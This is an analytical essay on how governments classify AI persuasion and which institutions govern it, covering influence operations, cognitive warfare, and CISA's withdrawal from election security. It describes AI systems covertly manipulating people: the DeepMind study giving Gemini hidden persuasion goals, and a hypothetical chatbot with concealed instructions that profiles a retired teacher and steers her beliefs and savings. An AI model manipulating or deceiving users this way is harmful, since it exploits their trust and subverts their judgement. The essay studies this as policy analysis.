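# AI Persuasion and the Risk Categories That Decide Who Governs It

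## AI persuasion and how a category assigns an institution

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence, today mostly chatbots built on large language models, to change what people believe, feel or do. Governments and companies regard it as a risk but disagree about what kind. Some officials classify it under cybersecurity, others under military and intelligence work, consumer protection or elections. Some regulators and AI developers treat it as a hazard of the model itself.

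Each risk category falls to its own institution, which can act only on the part of the problem that its law covers. In the United States, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps defend federal civilian networks and critical infrastructure. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces laws against unfair or deceptive business practices and anticompetitive conduct. The Federal Election Commission (FEC) administers federal campaign-finance law and enforces it in civil cases. In the European Union, the European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models, the legal term for models that can do many different tasks and be built into many products.

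### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Persuasion, in the broad sense, means changing a person's beliefs, attitudes or actions through communication, whether or not the means are fair. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their ability to weigh reasons. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, treats manipulation as a subset of persuasion, and deception as manipulation in which someone deliberately causes a false belief. It treats coercion and nudging as separate categories, because coercion forcibly restricts a person's options and nudging rearranges them.

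Other writers use "persuasion" more narrowly. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, the Oxford researcher Felix Simon (2026) reserves the word for giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and contrasts it with manipulation. The disagreement is mostly about vocabulary, but the broad sense has a practical advantage because it lets an investigator establish that a conversation changed someone's mind before deciding whether it did so fairly.

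That second judgement can be hard. According to *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), manipulation often operates covertly, by obscuring the influencer's intentions or by using emotional and cognitive weaknesses to get past a person's scrutiny. But a health service's chatbot that truthfully tells a smoker in vivid detail what emphysema does to the lungs is giving a reason and appealing to fear at the same time.

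Persuasion is usually assumed to be intentional, which also causes problems. In *Artificial Influence*, Burtell and Woodside (2023) drop that requirement for AI systems and count any process by which a system alters its users' beliefs as persuasion. Their example is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who concluded in 2022 that the company's LaMDA model was sentient, though Google did not intend to convince him of this. A rule that covers only intentional persuasion would not cover his case.

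Akbulut and colleagues separate process harm, which manipulation always causes because it subverts a person's own deliberation, from outcome harm, which occurs only if the attempt succeeds and leaves the person worse off. They found that how often a model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict whether people changed their minds. They acknowledge that their measure of success counts any change of belief or behaviour, whether fair or manipulative arguments produced it. Legislators have had to choose between the two kinds of harm, and Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative practices only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The ban therefore does not cover a failed attempt that was never likely to hurt anyone.

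### One chatbot, four operators

A model's ability to change minds is a property of the model, but the effects of using it depend on who runs it, whom it reaches and whether those people pay attention. The same ability, as Simon notes, could help people quit smoking or help a swindler take their money, and getting people's attention may be harder than persuading them.

Burtell and Woodside use two imagined cases to show how little the technology has to change between uses. In the first, a user asks a companion chatbot what to have for dinner, and it suggests a restaurant that has paid for the mention. In the second, a similar chatbot asks what the user thought of a political debate and steers the conversation to cast doubt on one candidate.

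Suppose an operator writes a view into a chatbot's instructions, where users cannot see it, and the chatbot tries to persuade each user of that view. It talks with users about whatever they like and records what each one believes, fears and trusts. It uses this record to pick the arguments most likely to work on that person, and tries others if the first ones fail. Nothing in the software refers to nations, products, candidates or money. Such a system is plausible, since Akbulut and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro model covert goals of this kind and had it talk with volunteers about public policy, finance and health.

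Now let four operators rent the chatbot.

| Operator | Audience | Purpose | Category that fits most readily |
|---|---|---|---|
| A foreign state | Citizens of a rival country | To weaken support for a military alliance | Military and intelligence, or cybersecurity |
| An advertiser | Possible customers | To sell gold coins | Consumer protection |
| A political campaign | Undecided voters | To win votes for a candidate | Elections |
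| A fraudster | People with savings | To get them to send money to a sham investment account | Consumer protection, or criminal law |

Suppose one user is a retired teacher who lost money when a local bank failed. All four versions of the chatbot learn this and use it, though the first ten minutes of their conversations with her could be identical. For the foreign state, the chatbot argues that a government that could not protect her savings should not spend money on allies. For the advertiser, it argues that gold is safer than a deposit. For the campaign, it brings up the opposing candidate's vote against stricter banking rules. For the fraudster, it recommends moving her remaining money into an account the fraudster controls.

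The way a person is influenced also doesn't determine the category. Of the four, only the fraudster has to lie about the subject itself. The foreign state could use true statements and sound arguments while hiding who was paying for them, and the domestic campaign could frighten the teacher with half-truths under its own name. Someone who cared only about manipulation might therefore worry more about the campaign, while an official who cared about foreign interference would worry about the state.

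A regulator of models is in a different position from the other regulators. All four operators may be using the same underlying model, and its developer or the AI Office can have it examined before any of them appears. At that stage, neither can know from the model alone who the operators will be.

### Four questions about any category

Four questions bring out what follows once officials have placed a case like the teacher's in a category:

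- Who may act? This may be an agency, a court, a military command or the company that made the model, and sometimes several of them at once.
- On what trigger? A trigger is the fact that must be present before an agency may act, such as a foreign sponsor, a sale or a candidate.
- With what powers? A body that can only publish a warning is in a different position from one that can demand documents, impose a fine or order changes to a product.
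- By what measure? A measure is the quantity an institution uses to judge harm or success, such as accounts removed or money lost.

The trigger usually matters most in deciding whether an agency can act, because a small change of fact can remove it. Suppose the coin dealer stops selling coins through the chatbot and has it argue instead that gold should be tax-free. The operator, users and methods stay the same, but the conversation no longer involves a sale, it mentions no candidate, and the sponsor is domestic. An agency whose authority depends on a sale, a candidate or a foreign sponsor cannot act, however manipulative the conversation is.

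A gap is a harm that no institution can act on, or that the responsible institution cannot detect. The way an institution measures its work can create the second kind of gap. For example, an agency that counts the fake accounts it has helped remove will record very little when one openly registered chatbot holds a million private conversations.

### Why the filing matters

Scholars studied the consequences of classification decisions long before chatbots existed. *Sorting Things Out* (Bowker and Star, 1999) gives the most general account. It defines a classification system as a set of boxes into which people put things to do some kind of work, including bureaucratic work. Ideally, such a system sorts by consistent principles, its boxes do not overlap, and together they cover everything. Bowker and Star found no working system that met these requirements and doubted that any could.

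The categories for AI persuasion fail on each count. They are based on different principles. The military category is defined by the adversary, consumer protection by the transaction, election law by the subject of the message, and model regulation by the technology. The categories also overlap, since a foreign state can try to sway an election, and the coin dealer's tax campaign suggests that they leave some cases out.

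Bowker and Star give a historical example of how much a category can matter. By 1930, the international classification of causes of death treated an adult's starvation as a misfortune and a child's as homicide. The physical cause was the same, but only the child's category implied a culprit. Every category, they write, "valorizes some point of view and silences another". They do not think this is avoidable, or even necessarily bad. In the teacher's case, the consumer-protection category covers her lost savings but not her changed opinion of an alliance. Officials who later find that they chose a category badly may struggle to correct it, because changing an established public category tends to be slow, bureaucratic and contentious.

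Bowker and Star also help explain why people in different institutions can seem to be discussing the same problem when they are not. They use the term "boundary object" for something several communities share, with a loose common meaning and a stricter one within each community. "Manipulation" fits this description rather well. DeepMind's researchers can count it in a transcript, whereas the EU's prohibition also requires actual or likely significant harm.

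Classification explains what an institution notices. *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*, by the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, explains how an issue comes under one institution's control and why it tends to stay there. In their account, a stable policy has two supports: its image, the ideas through which people understand it, and its venue, the institution that decides it. The image limits what people argue about, while the venue's rules limit who may take part. Those in charge can dismiss everyone else as uninformed or irresponsible.

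Image and venue can also change together. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006), in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, describe the case of civilian nuclear power in the United States. While people associated it with economic progress and technical expertise, a closed group of specialists controlled the policy. Opponents then associated it with danger and environmental damage, and the specialists' monopoly began to collapse. When an issue's image changes, people who had stayed away feel qualified to intervene. They insist on new rules, the old agencies have to share power, and the resulting reforms remain in place after the public has lost interest. Because each venue has its own language, participants and limits, a campaign that fails in one may succeed in another. Baumgartner and Jones wrote in 1991, in a passage reproduced under the title *Subsystem collapse*, that a change of venue "can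 lead to dramatic reversals in policy outcomes".

People who describe the chatbot are therefore also making a case for which institution should govern it, such as the defence ministry if they call it a foreign weapon or the consumer regulator if they call it a defective product.

The word "security" is a special case because it can bring exceptional powers as well as a new venue. In their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*, Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory of securitisation, the process by which people turn an issue into a security issue. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains that they kept the traditional idea that security concerns survival but applied it to five sectors: military, environmental, economic, societal and political. *WMD WMD WMD* points out that the book divides securitisation into two stages. First, somebody argues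 that a threat to survival is urgent and must take priority. Then, if a significant audience accepts the argument, leaders can justify emergency measures that ordinary politics would not allow.

In an earlier essay, *Securitization and Desecuritization*, Wæver compared a state representative saying "security" to someone making a promise or naming a ship, because saying the word is itself an act. The speaker claims a special right to use whatever means are necessary to block the threat. Wæver doubted that treating an issue as a security matter was always an improvement, since it frames the issue in terms of threat and defence and gives the state a leading role. In the teacher's case, it would shift attention from whether the chatbot had misled her to who had sent it.

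The theory is weakest in its account of the audience. In *‘Securitization’ revisited*, Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka (2016) report that the original version left unclear who has to be convinced and how to tell whether they have been. They cite research on Britain's decision to invade Iraq in 2003, when Tony Blair lacked the public's support but obtained Parliament's formal agreement. So one audience may grant a government emergency powers while another remains unpersuaded. A poll showing public alarm about foreign chatbots would not, by itself, establish that securitisation had taken place.

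### The rival view

The argument so far assumes that the category determines which institution takes charge. On a rival view, the category is closer to an effect, because politicians and agencies already know which institution they want in charge and choose the category to suit. For example, a president who trusts the military more than the trade regulator would classify the chatbot as a weapon, and a legislator who wants nothing done would prefer whichever category belongs to the weakest agency.

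The same authors supply much of the support for this view. Wæver writes that those in power "can always try to use the instrument of securitization" to gain control of an issue. Baumgartner and Jones observe that agency heads typically have policies they want to promote, and that institutions compete for control of important issues. The historical cases also don't readily separate cause from effect. In the late 1960s, press coverage, public concern and congressional hearings about crime all rose together, and federal spending on crime and justice then doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Baumgartner and colleagues say it is impossible to tell which of the three was the primary cause.

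The two views are partly compatible, because choosing a category for the sake of its institution makes sense only if the category helps to deliver that institution, along with its trigger and powers. They disagree about what would happen if the label changed but the officials stayed the same. If categories matter in their own right, the teacher's chances of getting help should change with the label, but if they merely follow political preferences, the same officials should reach much the same result under either label.

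## The case for treating it as a cybersecurity problem

People who treat AI persuasion as a cybersecurity problem are mostly concerned with influence operations, which are organised, usually covert efforts to shape the views or conduct of a chosen audience. Like hacking campaigns, these operations need accounts, web domains, servers and a way to hide who runs them, and security teams have long experience of finding and dismantling such infrastructure. CISA took this view before 2025. The EU's cybersecurity agency (ENISA), its diplomatic service (the European External Action Service, or EEAS) and threat-intelligence teams at AI companies such as OpenAI also hold it. Of the four chatbots that might talk to the retired teacher, these groups would start with the one the foreign state had rented, and they would ask who was running it before considering whether its arguments were any good.

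### What hackers and propagandists have in common

Magonara and Malatras (2022), in *Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference (FIMI) and Cybersecurity*, tested how far the two overlap. They examined 33 events from January 2020 to mid-June 2022 that ENISA had collected from public sources, all apparently meant to manipulate information. They coded each event using MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of hacking techniques, and DISARM, a catalogue of disinformation techniques that volunteers modelled on ATT&CK. Cyberattacks mattered most early in an operation, when intruders could steal material to publish or take over accounts that people already trusted. Investigators had named a culprit in only about a third of the events, and they had relied on cybersecurity analysis to do so.

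The evidence is weaker than it looks. ENISA is a cybersecurity agency and drew the events from its own monitoring, so the sample probably favours cases that involved some hacking. The most common hacking tactic, "resource development", includes buying a domain or opening an account, which people do lawfully every day. Magonara and Malatras offer the results only as a first indication.

Another, perhaps better, argument for the category is that security analysts don't have to decide what is true. The EU's term is foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI), which the EEAS defines as a "mostly non-illegal pattern of behaviour" that is manipulative, intentional and coordinated. An analyst can therefore look for invented personas or synchronised posting without assessing what the posts say. That suits a government agency, since officials who rule on the truth of political claims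 soon face accusations of censorship.

AI has also made the operations cheaper to run. The EEAS (2026) recorded 540 incidents in 2025, of which 147 involved AI, up from 41 the year before. Russian and Chinese operators used AI to write, translate and voice their material, although much of the output was poor and attracted little genuine engagement.

### A Chinese operation, from first clue to ban

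OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reports that the company banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. One group, which OpenAI called the "Data Center Bandwagon" campaign, produced short English comments and pictures blaming AI data centres for Americans' rising electricity costs. The other, "Tech and Tariffs", mostly produced comments and cartoons attacking American tariffs and technology policy.

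Investigators begin such a case by collecting indicators, the traces that connect one account with another or with a place. Here the users wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese while asking for English text, and reached ChatGPT through VPNs because OpenAI doesn't offer it in China. Some also asked ChatGPT to polish work reports that discussed building believable Facebook personas, keeping backup accounts and avoiding detection. One user called their accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform. A social network would have seen only the finished posts, whereas OpenAI could read the instructions for them, including one that cartoons should show President Trump but not Xi Jinping.

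Investigators next describe what the operators did in terms that other investigators can compare. DISARM divides behaviour into tactics (what the operator is trying to achieve at each stage), techniques (how) and procedures (the particular combination, which may point to a particular group). OpenAI did not use DISARM's labels in its report, but the conduct fits them easily. Making the comic strips about electricity prices counts as developing content, posing as immigrants, mothers and clerks as establishing legitimacy, and using hashtags as maximising exposure. An analyst who finds the same combination elsewhere has a reason to suspect the same people.

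A platform or researcher may make a technical attribution from the evidence, and a government may make a political one in an official statement. OpenAI's technical attribution was that the data-centre accounts probably belonged to a social-media team at a private Chinese company working for provincial-level government clients. It judged that the tariff accounts were likely supporting the interests of the Chinese Communist Party, but could not establish which institution employed their operators. Such uncertainty is normal. The EEAS attributed 29% of its 2025 incidents to Russia and 6% to China. The other 65% were unattributed but showed signs of coordination with Russian or Chinese networks.

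Investigators then share what they have found. The EEAS encodes its incidents in STIX, a data format that cybersecurity teams use to exchange threat information between machines. OpenAI published a written account with screenshots. In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 set up a voluntary channel for companies and the federal government to share cyberthreat indicators, a category that did not clearly include political cartoons. The act expired on 30 January 2026, and Congress was still considering its renewal in April, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

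The last step is removal. OpenAI banned the ChatGPT accounts, and X appears to have suspended some connected accounts on its own initiative. But a ban works only on the company's own service, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) had already noted in February that operators rarely depend on one service. OpenAI also reported that Chinese "cyber special operations" emphasise Chinese open-weight models, which operators can run on their own machines, where no AI company can read their prompts or close their accounts.

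OpenAI is an interested party because it depends on data centres and because the X accounts it linked to the tariff campaign falsely claimed that hackers had stolen ChatGPT users' data. That link is plausible but indirect. None of the accounts appeared to post text from OpenAI's models, and OpenAI connected them to the campaign through reposts and because accounts from both groups quoted the same post within hours. The operators of the data-centre campaign attached their comments to legitimate news stories about electricity prices, and OpenAI accepts that they were exploiting existing public concerns. An American who opposes a local data centre might make the same argument in the same words. The Chinese campaign was an operation because it concealed who was speaking, so exposing it does not refute the argument.

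### When nobody has broken in

Computer-misuse law mainly covers unauthorised access. The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, chiefly punishes people who enter a computer without permission or go further than their permission allows, and Britain's Computer Misuse Act starts from the same idea. The teacher opened her chatbot herself. Nobody stole her password or put software on her laptop, so a cybercrime unit has no break-in to investigate, whoever the operator is. The Chinese users broke OpenAI's rules by disguising their location, but US courts have been reluctant to treat a breach of a website's terms as hacking.

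Prosecutors have had to rely on other laws. In July 2024 the Justice Department disrupted a Kremlin-backed bot farm that ran accounts on X for fictitious Americans. The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* describes how the department has pursued foreign bot operations under sanctions and money-laundering laws, and has separately charged foreign operatives under the foreign agent registration law. These laws depend on a foreign connection or the movement of money. If a domestic company ran the same bot farm with its own lawful funds, prosecutors would have much less basis for charges.

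CISA gets involved when a threat concerns critical infrastructure. The Department of Homeland Security gave election systems that status in January 2017, covering voting machines, registration databases and polling places. CISA could then offer election offices security assessments, help with incident planning, and practice exercises, but it could not order a website to remove a post. The designation did not cover voters' opinions, so CISA always had to justify its work on false information by arguing that lies about voting damage the voting system.

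The EU has more instruments, but each can be used only under certain conditions. According to the EEAS, sanctions require that the conduct fall under an existing sanctions regime, that investigators identify who is responsible, and that the member states agree unanimously. Police can act only on a criminal offence. Platforms can act on breaches of their own terms, and regulators can fine large platforms that neglect their duties under the EU's Digital Services Act. The EEAS wants to combine these powers to attack the "kill chain", a military and cybersecurity term for the steps an attacker must complete, from raising money to spreading the message. One attraction of targeting the supply of fake accounts is that police don't have to judge the opinions posted from them. In Operation SIMCARTEL in 2025, for example, European police arrested seven cybercriminals and dismantled a network behind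 49 million fake accounts.

In the teacher's case, these bodies would have little evidence to act on unless somebody traced the chatbot to the foreign state sponsoring it. The chatbot has no fake followers, and its conversations are private. The model's developer might spot the hidden instructions and end the operator's access, but it would be enforcing its contract with the operator.

### Phishing and cloned voices

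Persuasion fits the cybersecurity category best when an attacker uses it to get into a computer. In a phishing attack, the attacker sends a message to trick someone into giving up a password or opening a harmful file. ATT&CK lists targeted phishing under "initial access". Logging in with the stolen password is then the unauthorised access that computer-misuse law requires.

AI lets an attacker write fluent messages in any language and tailor them to each recipient, but the defences do not depend on how well the message reads. A company can filter its mail, limit what each employee's account can open, or require a physical security key, so that a stolen password is useless on its own. Its security team can also tell whether an attack worked by checking whether anyone gave up a login. Hardly anyone would object to blocking phishing emails on the grounds that they contribute to political debate.

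Voice-clone fraud fits nearly as well. A caller who imitates a finance director's voice to persuade a clerk to transfer money may never access the company's network, and prosecutors would then look to fraud law. The security team can still prevent the loss by requiring the clerk to call back on a known number before paying. AI companies have good reason to handle such cases alongside hacking and propaganda. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) takes this approach, with ten cases ranging from covert influence and cyber threats to deceptive job offers.

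Whether the teacher's fraudster commits a computer crime can depend on a single detail. He commits one if he persuades her to reveal her online banking password and logs in as her. If he persuades her to make the transfer herself, he has probably committed only fraud, though she loses the same money. Magonara and Malatras made a similar distinction when deciding what counts as information manipulation. They included phishing only where it helped to manipulate public information, for instance by capturing an account that could spread disinformation.

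### What the numbers count

The number of removed accounts is the easiest figure to publish, but it is hard to interpret because it rises both when operators create more fakes and when investigators get better at finding them. Time to detection, the interval between an operation's start and its discovery, is a better measure of the defenders' performance, but calculating it requires knowing when the operation began. Reuters' *OpenAI says Chinese propaganda is being deployed to foment dissent over tariffs* (2026) dates the Chinese activity to late 2025 and early 2026. OpenAI published its findings in June without saying when it had first noticed the accounts.

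Reach is closer to what people care about. Magonara and Malatras tried at first to rate an event's seriousness by its duration and its effects in the real world. They found duration hard to establish, partly because an operation that seems to have ended may only have paused, and settled on a four-level scale of how far the event spread:

| Level | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1. Very low | Only the network that launched the material shared or noticed it |
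| 2. Low | People outside that network shared or noticed it |
| 3. Medium | It led to harmless action offline, such as a peaceful demonstration |
| 4. High | It led to harmful action offline, such as an attack on people or property |

OpenAI rates campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which the investigator Ben Nimmo published in 2020. Its six categories range from material that stays in one community on one platform, through pickup by mainstream media and celebrities, to material that prompts a policy change or a call for violence. OpenAI put the "Tech and Tariffs" campaign in Category One. The campaign was on one platform and showed no sign of breakout, and most of the posts OpenAI found had little or no visible engagement. OpenAI did not assign the data-centre campaign a category, but found no evidence that the campaign had spread meaningfully beyond its own accounts.

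None of these measures shows whether anyone changed their mind. A post that a million people laugh at has more reach than a private conversation that convinces one person. Even the upper levels of the ENISA scale record what people did without establishing that the operation caused it. To establish that, an investigator would need to know what the audience believed before and after seeing the material, and how the beliefs of similar people who never saw it changed over the same period. OpenAI's inference from low engagement to low effect is reasonable for public posts that nobody read, but it would not work for the teacher's chatbot, whose whole audience is one person paying close attention.

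The figures also depend on which platforms' data investigators can get. In the EEAS's 2025 data, 88% of roughly 43,000 pieces of content came from X. The EEAS attributes this partly to the fake-account networks on X and partly to X's data being easier to obtain than other large platforms' data.

### CISA's rise and retreat

The 2017 designation was unpopular at first. State officials of both parties feared federal mandates and interference in polling places, and their national association called it "legally and historically unprecedented" (Votebeat, 2026). Many came to rely on the federal help. After Congress created CISA in 2018, the agency set up a war room for every federal election through 2024, where it exchanged intelligence with state and local officials. It also tried to teach the public about foreign disinformation and the safeguards in American voting.

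This work took CISA into domestic politics. In 2020 it publicly contradicted President Trump's claims that the election had been stolen, and its head lost his job (NPR, 2025). CISA staff had also forwarded reports of false election posts to social-media companies, and this became one of the complaints in *Murthy v. Missouri*, a free-speech case that reached the Supreme Court.

After Trump returned to office in 2025, the agency reversed course. In a letter to Congress that March, CISA (2025) said that, under an executive order against "federal censorship", it had reviewed its work on false information and was taking action regarding employees who had taken part. It had paused all election security activities during a wider review. It had also ended federal funding for several activities of the Election Infrastructure Information Sharing and Analysis Center (EI-ISAC), through which election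 offices exchanged warnings and received monitoring services. A spokesperson said this would save about $10 million a year, according to Democracy Docket's *Cybersecurity Agency Ends Support to Election Security Program*.

The critics' main reason was legal. A spokesperson told Votebeat that under President Biden CISA had acted outside its statutory authority, "to include electioneering and censorship". A narrower version of this complaint has some merit. A false post does not damage a voting machine, and an agency allowed to protect public confidence in infrastructure could justify intervening in almost any political argument. Defenders can reply that a lie about the date of an election keeps people from voting as surely as a broken machine does. They also point out that the cuts went well beyond speech. The Brennan Center (2026), which campaigns for voting rights, argued that the lost monitoring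 services had let participants see nationwide patterns of activity. Objections to CISA's dealings with social-media companies do not justify ending the monitoring of county networks for intrusions.

The episode is also some evidence for the rival view that officials choose a category to suit the result they want. CISA still had its 2018 statute, and elections still counted as critical infrastructure, when new officials stopped work that their predecessors had considered part of the agency's job. The cybersecurity label alone could not protect that work, and it gave the new officials their justification for stopping it, because they could say they were returning a cybersecurity agency to cybersecurity.

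By August 2026 CISA had lost about a third of its workforce. *State voting officials join CISA security call with election 85 days away* (Landers, 2026) adds that the FBI had reduced its election-security work and that the director of national intelligence had gutted the Foreign Malign Influence Center. Congress had directed the administration to restore the EI-ISAC's funding, but in September Padilla and Morelle (2026), the senior Democrats on the two congressional committees that oversee elections, complained that it had not. *This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections* (Clark and Mannix, 2026) reports that the president's 2027 budget would cut another $700 million from CISA and could lead to 900 more layoffs.

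CISA published an election security plan 40 days before the November midterms. ABC News' *40 days to midterms* (2026) reports that the plan covered software flaws, break-ins to registration databases, insiders and bomb threats, but named no specific 2026 threat from Russia, Iran or China. Several secretaries of state said CISA no longer provided live exercises or penetration tests, in which hired hackers look for weaknesses. Minnesota expected to pay private firms about $250,000 for such tests. West Virginia's Republican secretary of state, Kris Warner, was more satisfied. He said CISA still reviewed his state's public websites for free, and a former CISA adviser hired by his office was filling any gaps. The day before the vote, the *New York Times* reported that CISA would be largely absent, as quoted in Political Wire's *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

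The EU, by contrast, expanded its monitoring and early-warning work in 2025. The EEAS also opened a FIMI Situational Awareness Hub that year to turn its analysis into faster responses.

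## The case for treating it as a military and intelligence problem

While CISA was withdrawing from its work on foreign influence, other American officials were arguing that such influence is a form of conflict and that the armed forces and intelligence agencies should respond to it. Many of them call it cognitive warfare. This military term has no agreed definition, but it refers to contests over how an opponent's people perceive and decide. The category applies when the operator is a foreign adversary, so of the four operators who might rent the chatbot, only the foreign state would interest a military command.

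### The argument from rivalry

Shawn Chenoweth is the first Director of Cognitive Advantage at the US National Security Council, which advises the president. In an interview with The Cipher Brief, a national-security news site, he listed the traditional instruments of national power as diplomacy, information, the military and the economy. He said everyone knows who runs diplomacy, the military and the economy, but for decades hardly anyone had brought a president an option based on information. He wants to supply options that "aren't just warheads on foreheads" or economic threats.

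His main argument is that the United States is so strong economically and militarily that other states can deal with it in only two ways, "asymmetrically and stupidly". States that choose the asymmetric way compete in the "gray zone" below open war, by trying to change what people think and do. If he is right, buying more ships and missiles will not deter influence operations, and may make them more attractive.

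Chenoweth also argued that exposing fake accounts and false stories is not enough, because much foreign influence involves no lie. A government can offer another country's newspapers a free wire service on condition that they use it, which makes it harder for stories the government dislikes to get into print. It can also promote the view that authoritarian rule is more stable than liberal democracy, which some people sincerely believe. A security analyst looking for intruders or invented personas might find nothing in either case. Chenoweth proposed joining the argument, continuously and on a large scale, because nobody can control the information space the way an armoured brigade can control a road junction.

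Chenoweth complained that rivals outspend the United States. By his estimate, China spends more than $48 billion a year on these activities, Russia about $2.6 billion and Iran about $1.8 billion, while all the relevant American programmes "might approach $1.2 billion", not all of which is spent. He did not explain how he reached these figures. The total for China must depend heavily on what one counts, since the Communist Party's propaganda system addresses its own citizens as well as foreigners. Spending is also a poor guide to effect, and Chenoweth did not go as far as saying that the rivals outperform the United States.

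*Cognitive Warfare*, a Small Wars Journal article by the retired American officers Charles Cleveland, Daniel Brookes and David Maxwell, summarises a report by NATO's Chief Scientist. The report treats propaganda, psychological operations and hacking as means of gaining an advantage in decision-making. It analyses an attack through the "OODA loop", a military model in which people observe, orient themselves, decide and act. An attacker can interfere at any of these steps. The report lists three jobs for defenders: reducing the adversary's ability to influence behaviour, improving the thinking of their own people and machines, and helping people recover when an attack succeeds. Girodano (2026) concludes in *Cognitive Warfare 2026*, a commentary for the US National Defense University, that the decisive terrain "is often not geographic".

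A NATO research report republished by The Republic of Agora (2023) lists seven areas of knowledge that allies should fund, including cognitive neuroscience, social and cultural science, and "technology and force multipliers". Its stated purposes are defence and strengthening NATO's own "technological edge and strategic advantage". Cleveland and his co-authors want the Pentagon to adopt the Chief Scientist's framework, though two of them run a centre that promotes "narrative intelligence", one of the capabilities they recommend.

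In July 2025, the Senate Armed Services Committee used China as its example in describing an "urgent need for a coherent understanding of and investment in cognitive warfare". Station HYPO, a blog that reposted a *Washington Times* story on the committee's report, also quotes the Pentagon's assessment that China's People's Liberation Army is exploring "neurocognitive warfare" based on neuroscience and psychology. The examples range from deepfake videos meant to confuse commanders to "brain control" weapons. These have little in common technically, so evidence for one doesn't support the other. Cheap synthetic voices already exist and need no breakthrough in neuroscience.

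### GoLaxy's internal documents

The most detailed evidence for this view is a collection of internal documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing company with links to the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. Brett Goldstein, a former Pentagon official, and Brett Benson, both of Vanderbilt University, described the documents in the *New York Times* in August 2025.

According to their account, GoLaxy's system gathers people's social media posts and builds a psychological profile of each person. It then generates messages to suit the profile, delivers them through lifelike personas and adapts as the target responds. This closely resembles the imaginary chatbot that talks to the teacher. The company had compiled profiles of at least 117 members of Congress and more than 2,000 other American political figures and opinion leaders. The documents also described work in Hong Kong, around the time of the 2020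 national security law, and in Taiwan before its 2024 election.

GoLaxy denied to the newspaper that it had built a bot network or a psychological profiling tool, or done the election work. Even if the documents are accurate, they are better evidence of what the company could and wanted to do than of what it achieved. Companies exaggerate in proposals to customers, and a file on a senator does not show that anyone tried to influence the senator. Nobody has published a measurement of how many people in Hong Kong or Taiwan changed their minds.

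The GoLaxy case does support the claim that civilian bodies have limited reach. An American consumer regulator has little power over a company in Beijing with no American customers, and AI companies cannot ban operators who run open-weight models themselves. An intelligence agency could try to infiltrate the company, and a military command could disrupt its servers. But university researchers told the public about GoLaxy, and people who know about such profiling can be warier of it without any military operation.

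### The definition that did not appear

The review *Defining Cognitive Warfare*, published on the journal site TDHJ, traces the term to a 1996 publication but finds that 94% of the scholarly literature dates from 2021 or later. That is partly why people use the term so differently. One of the broadest definitions, published in Small Wars Journal (2026), covers biological, psychological and social operations and their effects on every other kind of warfare.

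The Senate committee thought the confusion was doing harm. In its report on the defence bill, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2025, S. Rept. 119-39), it gave Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth until 31 March 2026 to define cognitive warfare, explain how it relates to existing doctrine, and say which Pentagon organisations are responsible for it. It also directed him to assess the value of narrative intelligence, meaning intelligence about the story an adversary is trying to build, by the same date.

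This requirement may come from the committee's report rather than the 2026 defence act, which commentators usually cite. The wording they describe matches the report, and the *Washington Times* story presented the deadline as conditional on the final legislation. Departments normally follow instructions in committee reports but are not legally bound by them. If the requirement appears only in the report, Hegseth did not break the law by missing the deadline.

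Robert Green, an independent security researcher, pointed out in Small Wars Journal's *Cognitive Warfare Runs on Data* (2026) that no definition of cognitive warfare had appeared in public by 9 September. The 2026 National Defense Strategy did not define it either, and some people were arguing that the concept had no future in the Pentagon. Meanwhile, a senior defence official was warning that China and Iran were already using cognitive warfare to "alter the thinking of entire populations". The department may have answered Congress privately, but that would not tell other agencies or allies who was responsible.

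Legislators responded by asking for more reports and strategies. The committee's defence bill for fiscal 2027, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), went to the full Senate on 15 June with a section on a report about emerging technology and cognitive warfare (section 233) and another on developing a cognitive warfare strategy (section 1070). In the House, Cammack's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) proposed a separate strategy against foreign influence in the "cognitive domain". A companion amendment filed with the House Rules Committee would create an Office of Cognitive Security in the Pentagon to coordinate the work. None of these proposals would have force unless both chambers agreed to it.

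Cammack's text shows how narrow a military definition of the victim can be. Her strategy would assess influence aimed at members of the armed forces, military families and US "national security interests". That clearly covers a soldier's mother, but it covers the retired teacher only if somebody decides that her opinion of an alliance is a national security interest. By that standard, almost any political opinion might qualify.

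### Messages or personal data

Green's essay in Small Wars Journal is mainly an argument about what the missing definition should contain. He accepts that the best existing versions concentrate on human decisions, but thinks they leave out the mechanism. In his view, what separates cognitive warfare from old-fashioned propaganda is the use of personal data to fit a message to each person. He expects the choice of definition to decide which offices get the work:

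| Centre of the definition | What officials would look for | Who would take charge |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | Propaganda, psychological operations and the platforms that carry them | Military influence specialists |
| Personal data | Bulk theft, purchase and transfer of data that could be used for profiling | The Justice Department's data-security programme, reviewers of foreign investment, the FTC's children's-privacy staff and officials responsible for encryption |

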